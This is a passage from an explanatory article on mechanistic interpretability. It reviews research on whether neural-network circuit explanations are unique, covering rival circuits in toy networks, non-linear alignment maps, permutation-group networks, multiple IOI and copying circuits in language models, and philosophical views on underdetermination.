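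They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard image collection. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by several layers of three. They couldn't search the whole network, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Any circuit that worked for the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network must have at least 3,209 circuits. This shows that the problem also occurs in a bigger network trained on real images, although the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network.

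We can't infer from these experiments how many explanations to expect in a language model. A language model is far larger than these networks, which should increase the number, but it also does far more tasks, which should reduce it. The experiments covered only two to five neurons per layer and one to six tasks, and nobody knows how either trend continues over many orders of magnitude. Méloux and colleagues reasonably respond that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Researchers have since looked for rival circuits directly in language models.

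### A map that can fit anything

So far, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. In larger networks, a concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into a new list of numbers. They then match the algorithm's variables to those numbers instead of to neurons. To intervene, they apply the map, replace one or more of the numbers with the corresponding numbers from the source run, and reverse the map to turn the result back into neuron activity.

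The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map usually rotates the activity, so each new number measures activity along some direction. A non-linear map can also bend and stretch it in complicated ways. Distributed alignment search trains a map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's after interventions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, this test is almost meaningless. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map gives a perfect match. The proof needs five assumptions:

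| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| It is possible to number the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends | True of text, and of images with a fixed number of pixels |
| Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input | Almost certainly true of untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding; seems close to true in practice |
| Some activity at each layer can produce each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
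| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer | Likely for most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network solves the task | True of most networks that people would want to explain |

The proof works by having the map carry out the algorithm's computation. Suppose some layer of an XOR network has a different pattern of activity for each of the four inputs. A map could turn the patterns for inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) into the pairs (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4), respectively. Either number in a pair is enough to identify the input, so the first number can stand for any variable we choose. To make it stand for u, we declare that 0.1 means u = 0 and the other three values mean u = 1.

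Now take base (0, 0) and source (1, 0) again. Copying the first number from the source gives the pair (0.3, 0.1), which never arises in an ordinary run. The map can therefore turn this pair back into any activity that isn't already in use. The algorithm requires an output of 1, so we choose activity that makes the network output 1. We could choose activity that produces 0 instead if a different algorithm required it. Because activity is real-valued, there are infinitely many unused patterns for each output.

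Such a map is a lookup table of the right answers, and it would match the network to a rival algorithm just as well. But the theorem shows only that the map exists, and researchers might not be able to find it by training on a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps to see how well they did in practice. They tested a simple algorithm for IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The algorithm uses this variable to choose the next name.

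The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, because these models can't do IOI. The maps also did well on the two smallest trained models, which hadn't learned IOI either. Researchers who looked only at the scores might have concluded that an untrained model was carrying out the algorithm.

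In a further test, the maps scored low on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in their training. They had apparently learned what to do with particular names. Testing on new sentences wasn't enough to reveal this, because the maps scored well on those as long as the names had appeared in training.

A flexible map can also hide where a computation happens. In another experiment, a small network had to distinguish cases where two pairs of items both matched or both didn't from cases where only one pair matched. With linear maps, the score dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network had used the intermediate results by then. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer.

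### What linear maps assume

A linear map has to follow one rule for all activity, so it can't work as a lookup table. Once researchers have chosen a direction for u, replacing the number along that direction shifts the activity by a definite amount, and they can't decide separately where each unfamiliar combination should end up. The test can therefore fail, which makes a high score informative. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps' scores rose during training much as the model's accuracy did, and approached 100% only at the end.

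But this restriction assumes that networks represent concepts along directions, or in flat spaces made up of several directions. Steering and the Jacobian lens make the same assumption. The assumption often seems to work, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. A linear map can find the plane that contains the circle, but no single direction in that plane corresponds to the day.

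Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss things that a network represents, while unrestricted maps can find things that it doesn't. There is no agreed way to decide how complicated a map may be. Sutter and colleagues thought the close match between linear scores and the model's accuracy favoured linear representations, but said they couldn't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

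Allowing only linear maps doesn't make explanations unique, either. The 159 perfect matches for the XOR network paired variables with the original neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map. So a restriction on the map can rule out some algorithms and still leave several that fit.

### How a network combines permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about a network they could all study in full. The network receives two permutations, or rearrangements, of five items and has to work out the result of applying one after the other. This task generalises modular addition. There are 120 such permutations, so researchers can test the network on all 14,400 pairs.

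The first explanation came from *A Toy Model of Universality*, which proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For each candidate answer c, it then computes

score = trace of (matrix for a × matrix for b × inverse of the matrix for c)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the trace is twice the cosine that the small transformer computes. The evidence looked strong, because two patterns that the theory predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and keeping only those two cut the test loss by 70%.

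Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorted the permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the fifth item to first place. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

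To recognise that group, a neuron adds two numbers. One depends on where the first permutation sends the fifth item, and the other on which place the second permutation moves to the front. For example, the neuron adds −2 if the first permutation sends the fifth item to second place, and 2 if the second permutation moves the item in second place to the front. The sum is zero exactly when the two permutations together move the fifth item to the front. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of item and place hold is enough to identify the answer.

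Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix explanation fitted the coset explanation equally well. They also made predictions that the matrix explanation didn't. In their account, the network needs to know only whether a neuron's sum is zero, but the neuron outputs zero for negative sums too. When the researchers made negative sums count as positive, the loss fell, as they expected.

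In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then compared the two explanations. They concluded that both described the individual neurons correctly but neither fully explained how the neurons combine. In their own explanation, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For permutations of five items, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of these vectors. This accounts for the cosets, because many permutations leave a given vector unchanged.

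It also solved a puzzle from the first paper. Two of the possible sets of matrices are the same size, but networks learn one of them much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues judged each explanation by whether it could help prove that a network is accurate. The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which requires no understanding. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

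They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly, and calculated how much higher it scored the right answer than any wrong one. Then they calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised one's. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points higher than any wrong one, and the difference can change that margin by at most 3, the real network must also be right on that input. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of inputs that pass this test.

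They trained 100 networks and tried to prove the networks' accuracy in this way. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The matrix explanation couldn't provide a useful guarantee by itself, because it didn't specify how the neurons carried out the multiplication. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of those departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, such as leaving out some pairs of vectors.

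A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that the coset explanation is wrong. Wu and colleagues had to translate each explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic for cosets. But they also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset algorithm, and got similar results. So although the interventions could have ruled out the coset explanation, their results are only weak evidence for it.

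This dispute is less troubling than the XOR results, where the readings contradict each other about what a neuron does. The matrix and coset explanations turned out to describe two properties of the same neurons, so a more detailed explanation could include both. Other disagreements may not end this way, but this one suggests looking for a more complete explanation before concluding that a network has two. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) continues the work on these networks with a mathematical analysis of how such patterns arise for groups in general.

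### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation in their experiments. They question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. In a large network, researchers would also have to find the smallest circuit before they could apply this criterion.

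*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this search as choosing whether to keep or leave out each connection. With n connections there are 2ⁿ combinations, which for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small is a number with 9,781 digits. But a large number of combinations doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A long list of names can also be ordered in an enormous number of ways, yet a computer can sort it almost instantly because it doesn't have to try them all.

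Whether circuit discovery has a similar shortcut is a question for computational complexity theory. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham applied that theory to circuit discovery in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Méloux and colleagues cite the paper as showing that many questions about a network's internals are inherently hard to answer, and suggest that interpretability may therefore have fundamental limits.

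Hardness in this sense usually concerns the worst case, meaning that we shouldn't expect any method to find the smallest circuit quickly in every possible network. But the networks that make the problem hard may be artificial, and training might produce networks that are much easier to analyse. Worst-case hardness also doesn't prevent researchers from finding a useful circuit that isn't the smallest, or from checking how well a given circuit works. It has no direct bearing on identifiability, since a network could have a unique smallest circuit that is very hard to find, or thousands of equally small ones that are easy to find.

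Researchers use approximations, such as scoring each connection separately. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* avoids part of the problem by giving every connection a weight instead of keeping or removing it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated methods with provable guarantees. Without a guarantee, two methods may return different circuits for the same behaviour only because neither has found the smallest one.

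## Do language models have one circuit for each task?

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can search for a circuit many times, each time changing a detail that shouldn't matter, and compare the results. Several studies in 2026 did this and found that a model can yield many different circuits for one task, but their conclusions differ on whether those circuits do different things.

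Two circuits differ structurally if they contain different components or connections. They differ functionally if they give different answers, or reach the same answers by different steps. Circuits can differ structurally without differing functionally. For example, if two heads carry the same information to the same place, one circuit may include the first head and another the second, and both may carry out the same algorithm.

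### Changing the settings

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the model can change the score a lot.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices at once. The motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including an account of the system's general logic. A circuit could be part of that account, but it would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same system, would produce one that contradicted it.

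The test used the IOI task in GPT-2 small and varied how the circuit was found and evaluated, including the search method, the form of ablation, the measure of faithfulness and the wording of the prompts. Mahale took every option from a published implementation. One search method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of defensible settings. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

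Mahale then calculated a flip rate:

flip rate = share of pairs of combinations that lead to different claims

Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and five say a behaviour depends mainly on the early layers, three on the late layers and two on the middle ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 31 disagree, so the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 69%. For GPT-2 small it was 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41% of the total, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and many components. The next, at 28%, was that it depended mainly on late layers and few components. Mahale proposes that a claim should be considered fit to file only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it. The loosest standard considered was 80%.

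Agreeing on one setting in advance wouldn't solve this. Fixing the measure of faithfulness helped most, and the flip rate was still 59.4%.

However, much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The settings determined how many edges a circuit had. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

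Mahale also generated random circuits of matching sizes. With the original claims and size held fixed, 27% of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, compared with 42% of pairs of random circuits. The searches therefore found something real about the model, but not enough for analysts to agree on where the behaviour happens.

Even the 27% is hard to interpret, because nearly 90% of the same-size pairs come from the smallest and largest circuit sizes. Claims based on 10-edge circuits disagreed 45% of the time, while those based on 10,000-edge circuits never did, presumably because such large circuits include almost every component.

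The circuits themselves had little in common. The usual measure is

overlap = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them

The median overlap was 4%. Two 200-edge circuits with that overlap share about 15 of their 385 distinct edges. Two random sets of 200 edges would share about one. But the median also mixes circuits of different sizes. Almost a fifth of all the pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and their overlap can't exceed 0.1% even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

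### Changing the words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their settings fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth word. The rule is the same for any words, so it isn't obvious why a model would need different circuits for different words.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition they drew three fresh sets of words. They then used ACDC to find a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

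The circuits differed from band to band. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. In the largest model, two circuits overlapped by 39% on average if they came from the same band and by 37% if they came from different bands. This difference is small but statistically reliable, and from structure alone, one might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words with partly separate mechanisms.

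To test that idea, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits. They added them to the edges shared by all five conditions, and measured how much accuracy improved on each kind of word:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%, compared with 81% in the smallest model. So edges that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words. Only 1–2% of these edges turned up in all three searches for their own band. The circuits look specialised, but tests of what they do show no reliable difference, a mismatch the researchers call phantom specialisation.

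ACDC tests edges one at a time. If either of two edges can carry the information a task needs, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the other still works, and then it has to keep the second. Different words might change the measurements slightly, which could lead ACDC to keep the first edge instead.

If the circuits are variations on one mechanism, they should have a common core. In the largest model, the edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers then relaxed the requirement to edges present in at least three conditions, and this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. It contains the induction mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads that showed the induction pattern of attention were also in the stricter core of edges shared by all five conditions.

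The circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and tending to contain most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the main tests on matching a verb to its subject, edges specific to one band again transferred well, but the rare-word circuits were not larger and did not transfer better.

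### Could the tests detect a real difference?

Failing to find a functional difference means little if the tests couldn't have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, an experiment where they knew a difference existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer.

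Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and that memorised answers depended on the MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

So the tests can reveal separate mechanisms, at least when one uses attention and the other uses MLPs, but they might miss a subtler division inside a language model. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at all text positions at once, so it couldn't have shown two bands using the same edge at different positions.

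The researchers also found that a common way of testing circuits, source-level evaluation, makes them look better than they are. A head may have hundreds of outgoing connections, or edges, and a circuit may include only one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a component with at least one selected edge. In the largest Pythia model, the edges shared by all five conditions scored about 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level.

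Someone who used only the source-level test would think those few edges were a nearly complete explanation. The test also can't distinguish two rival circuits that use the same heads but different connections between them, because it turns both into the same larger circuit.

### The Lion King neurons

The same doubts apply to groups of neurons. In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons found with an attribution graph, the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24 and the model answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

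This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz (2026) investigated both questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

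Each question, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", had an unstated middle step. Yavuz ran the model on a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activity of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the answer to the middle step, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activity of 12 random neurons never did.

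Flipping the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. For other questions, one or two neurons were sometimes enough.

In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz also found two subsets that shared no neurons, each of which flipped the answer on its own. These subsets may not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Whether two such subsets exist therefore depends partly on how much higher the model scored its original answer than the alternative.

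Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the logit difference between "Scar" and "Simba" by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2, any five neurons will flip the answer, and we can easily choose two groups of five that don't overlap. If it starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but only the first case seems to have several independent explanations.

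The results fit this account. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. But Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, and presents the pattern as exploratory. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it couldn't find alternatives elsewhere in the model.

### Neurons that pass the usual checks

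Another experiment by Yavuz is more worrying for anyone who relies on ablation. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons looked like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

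Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions. If the neurons had carried information about France, this should have disturbed the answer, but it hardly changed anything. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a strength of 2.5. The model apparently relied on this steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular country or city.

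Random neurons are therefore not a sufficient comparison, because an ablation can damage an answer by removing something the model needs for many questions.

The neurons in the Lion King experiments did better on this check, though not perfectly. Patching in activity from the matching simpler question typically shifted the preference by 1.5 to 1.9 times the original gap between the two answers, more than enough to reverse it. Activity from an unrelated question still shifted it by about 0.9 times the gap. So the effect came partly from supplying "Simba" and partly from disrupting the original answer. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that these neurons represent only the middle step.

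### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally different circuits can be functionally interchangeable. Mahale considered this explanation for the conflicting claims about GPT-2 small and rejected it, because the circuits didn't tend to get the same prompts right. The evidence was a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

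kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits each get 90% of prompts right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Chance alone would produce that much agreement, so kappa is 0. If they made all the same mistakes, kappa would be 1. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of only 0.015.

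The two studies used the same software library, which Miller and colleagues had released, but they differed in most other ways.

| | Mahale | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Main task | IOI | Copying a word after a repeated phrase |
| What varied | The settings of the analysis | The words in the prompts |
| Search method | Mostly estimates each edge's importance separately | Removes edges one at a time and measures the effect |
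| Edges per circuit | 10 to 10,000 | About 400 to 3,600 |
| Circuit accuracy | From 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters |
| Main test of function | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right | Whether a circuit found with some words works on others |

Low accuracy explains only part of the conflict. At the low end, Mahale's circuits were right about 51% of the time, hardly better than choosing between the two names at random. Circuits that can't do a task will agree only by chance, and they aren't rival explanations of how the model does it. But kappa never rose above 0.047 at any size, even where accuracy reached 95%.

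For accurate circuits, kappa depends on a small number of mistakes. Two circuits could use the same main algorithm but fail on different prompts because they leave out different minor components. Zhang and colleagues' results make this plausible, since adding heads to the original IOI circuit made it reproduce many more of GPT-2 small's mistakes with little effect on its right answers. A low kappa would then show that the circuits differ in detail, but not whether they differ in anything more important.

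The evidence for interchangeable circuits has a similar weakness. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in models above 70 million parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. But these circuits were also more accurate, averaging 88–96% depending on the model. Two circuits that are each 88% accurate and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 79% of prompts, and two that are 96% accurate will agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore close to what chance would produce, and on this measure the studies' results may conflict much less than their conclusions do.

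Bayat Makou and colleagues rely more on transfer, which Mahale didn't test. Good transfer shows that a circuit found with one set of words still gives the right answer with another, but two circuits can both do that and use different steps. The researchers also copied the activity behind the answer from a prompt with rare words into a run with common words, and the four larger models switched to the copied answer at least 94% of the time. This is strong evidence that these models represent the answer the same way for both kinds of word. But the researchers did this in the full models, so it doesn't directly show that any two of the circuits work alike.

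The search methods may matter too. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided methods that estimate each edge's importance separately, because the chosen edges may not connect to one another. When they tested one on the copying task, with circuits the same size as ACDC's, it recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. Mahale used methods of this kind. If they perform as badly on IOI, the low kappa may be due more to the methods than to GPT-2 small.

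### Searching for rivals on purpose

A fourth study avoids the problem of inaccurate circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 and then searched for another, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero.

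Two circuits can therefore both do the task perfectly and still overlap little. Because neither made any mistakes, we can't compare their errors to tell whether they work in the same way.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, or 20 edges when the search ran without the penalty. This shared core is small compared with the one in the copying task, but with those 11 edges alone, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. They reduced the 11 edges to a chain of three, which runs from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. With that chain, the model was right 86.7% of the time.

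GPT-2 probably does not normally do the task this way. Wang and colleagues had classed the head in this chain as one that makes names less likely. With every other connection cut, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it may spread its attention evenly and suppress each name once for every time it appears. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that would suppress "John" twice and "Mary" only once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the chain solves the task with a head that makes the correct answer less likely in the intact model.

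Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. The full model's accuracy stayed above 99% when they removed any one of them, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. When they removed all three from circuits they had already found, the circuits' average accuracy fell to 52%. They then ran a new search that excluded all three edges, and found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They could find good circuits without the three edges after dividing the prompts by the order of the names. But that makes the task much easier, because if the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can succeed without detecting which name repeats.

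The number of circuits that qualify also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used a method called Edge Pruning to search for circuits that matched the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When circuits only had to favour the right name over the wrong one, the lowest overlap fell to 6%. Many different circuits can pass this looser test, including some that would give quite different probabilities to other words.

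It is therefore unclear whether accurate circuits that share few edges carry out the same algorithm. To find out, researchers would need to compare the circuits' intermediate results, for instance by copying a result from one circuit into another.

### What happens in larger models

None of these studies tests a frontier model. All of Mahale's results come from GPT-2, as do the main results of Chen and colleagues, and the largest models in the other two studies have 1.4 and 1.7 billion parameters. The studies also test abilities that small models already have.

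Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, the average overlap of circuits from the same band fell from 80% to 39%, while transfer efficiency rose from 81% to 97%. If both trends continued, circuits from a very large model would share few edges but work about equally well on each other's inputs. However, five models are a small basis for extrapolating that far, and the smallest did the task poorly, getting only 30% of prompts with rare words right and 67% of those with the most common words.

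Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that how well a model does the task matters more here than its size. That would be important for emergent capabilities, because circuits may be unstable for different reasons in a model that has only begun to gain an ability and one that has mastered it. Searching for the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, so repeating the comparison on much larger models would take a lot of compute.

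## Does it matter if several circuits fit?

When two circuits fit the same behaviour, one of them must be wrong only if the two contradict each other. Both might fit for other reasons.

### Why two circuits can both fit

More than one circuit may fit because the model contains two parts that do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the group that ran the XOR experiments, gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If researchers set B to zero, A still produces the right output every time, and B does the same if they set A to zero. So a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, as is one containing only B. Each is correct about the part it includes, but someone who knew only about A would wrongly expect to stop the behaviour by removing A. The redundancy makes each explanation incomplete,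 and researchers can complete it by adding the other part.

Two circuits can also be one mechanism described in different ways. Among the formulas that fitted the second XOR network, two differed only in whether high activity in a neuron meant "yes" or "no". That difference is as harmless as the choice between miles and kilometres. But it can be hard to tell whether two accounts differ only in description. In classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a moving object with different quantities and always predict the same motion. Méloux and colleagues cite them as theories that conflict about what exists, but they could equally well be called two ways of writing one theory.

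Accounts at different levels can also both be true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give an example from neuroscience, where one scientist treats a neuron's firing as a simple event and another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, the small modular-addition network adds by rotation, and 433 of its neurons follow particular formulas. Williams and colleagues add that lower levels aren't more real or important than higher ones, so the field can dismiss Hendrycks's charge that it is reductionist. On this view, circuits and higher-level descriptions needn't compete, provided that their predictions about the same thing agree.

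An explanation has a serious problem when a rival has the same purpose and works at the same level but disagrees about what the network does. In the XOR circuit, for example, the output took its value from one neuron in the first reading and from another in the second. Philosophers call it underdetermination when all the available evidence fits incompatible accounts equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a normal feature of reasoning from finite evidence, and notes that choosing between the accounts requires further assumptions or constraints.

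### Two rules with the same answers

Suppose researchers find two circuits for the IOI task. One picks the name that occurs only once, and the other picks the name that didn't come last. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", both pick "Mary", and they agree on every sentence of that form because the repeated name always comes last. But on "John was tired and John was thirsty, so Mary gave a drink to", the first circuit picks "Mary", which occurs once, and the second picks "John". What should the researchers say about the model before they try such a sentence?

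A realist would say that the model works in one particular way, and that the researchers need a stricter test to find out which. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a view of this kind. They argue that because a network contains implicit explanations, it is a well-defined question how well a proposed explanation fits it. The new sentence provides the stricter test. If the model answers "John", the once-only rule is wrong, at least as a complete account. (The model might use both rules and let the stronger one win, in which case they are redundant parts and not rivals.)

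Simplicity, one of the criteria scientists use to choose between theories that fit the data, is little help to a realist here because the two rules are about equally simple. With nodes A and B, choosing the simplest circuit would give the wrong answer. The correct account includes both nodes, but the smallest faithful circuits are A alone and B alone, and nothing favours one over the other.

An intervention can distinguish the circuits. If researchers force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. But this was easy because we knew where the redundant parts were. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates in a large network.

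Pluralists think different purposes can call for different accounts. Williams and colleagues object to the search for what they call the One True Decomposition, a single correct way to divide a network into parts. One of their examples is feature splitting. Researchers find a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the settings of a sparse autoencoder, and they have no principled way to choose. This is the defect many people take it to be only if a single set of features must be right. Williams and colleagues would judge each set by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

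This is convincing for broad and narrow features, but it gives no reason to keep both IOI rules. They serve the same purpose, and at least one must be wrong about the new sentence. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026), a philosophical work on how theories at different levels connect, defends a more limited pluralism. It allows several accounts to coexist if the underlying theory leaves the choice open and each account meets certain completeness conditions. It also warns against judging accounts by usefulness alone, because an account can predict well while failing a condition that nobody has noticed.

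A pragmatist asks only whether an explanation helps people predict and control the model, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team now tends to do. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism similarly holds that a good theory gets observable results right and needn't be true of anything hidden. By that standard, researchers can use sparse features without claiming that these are the model's real concepts.

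Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this point. Critics had argued that researchers who intervene on a network may activate a dormant pathway and so misdescribe how the network normally works. Part of the reply was that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network.

Either IOI rule will do for someone who will only use the standard sentences. But safety researchers usually want to know what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and then it matters which rule is right. The pragmatist therefore wants the same experiment as the realist. They disagree mainly about whether to run it when nobody has a use for the answer.

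A fourth option is to study the whole class of circuits that pass the test. Chen and colleagues prove that such classes exist. The number of possible combinations of edges grows so fast with a model's size that some very different combinations must produce almost the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences in output won't change the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm may draw one member of this class each time it runs.

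For the IOI rules, researchers would report that the model picks either the name that occurs once or the name that didn't come last, and that the two differ when the last name is the one that occurs once. Before the experiment, this seems the best of the four answers, because it claims no more than the evidence supports and suggests which sentence to try next. But the class depends on the test, and two circuits in the same class may still work differently, because a further test can eliminate some of the circuits that fit perfectly but can't add any. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to define sameness more strictly. It gives a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent and proves how that criterion relates to the similarity of networks' internal representations.

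### Explanations as estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some regions passed the statistical test by chance.

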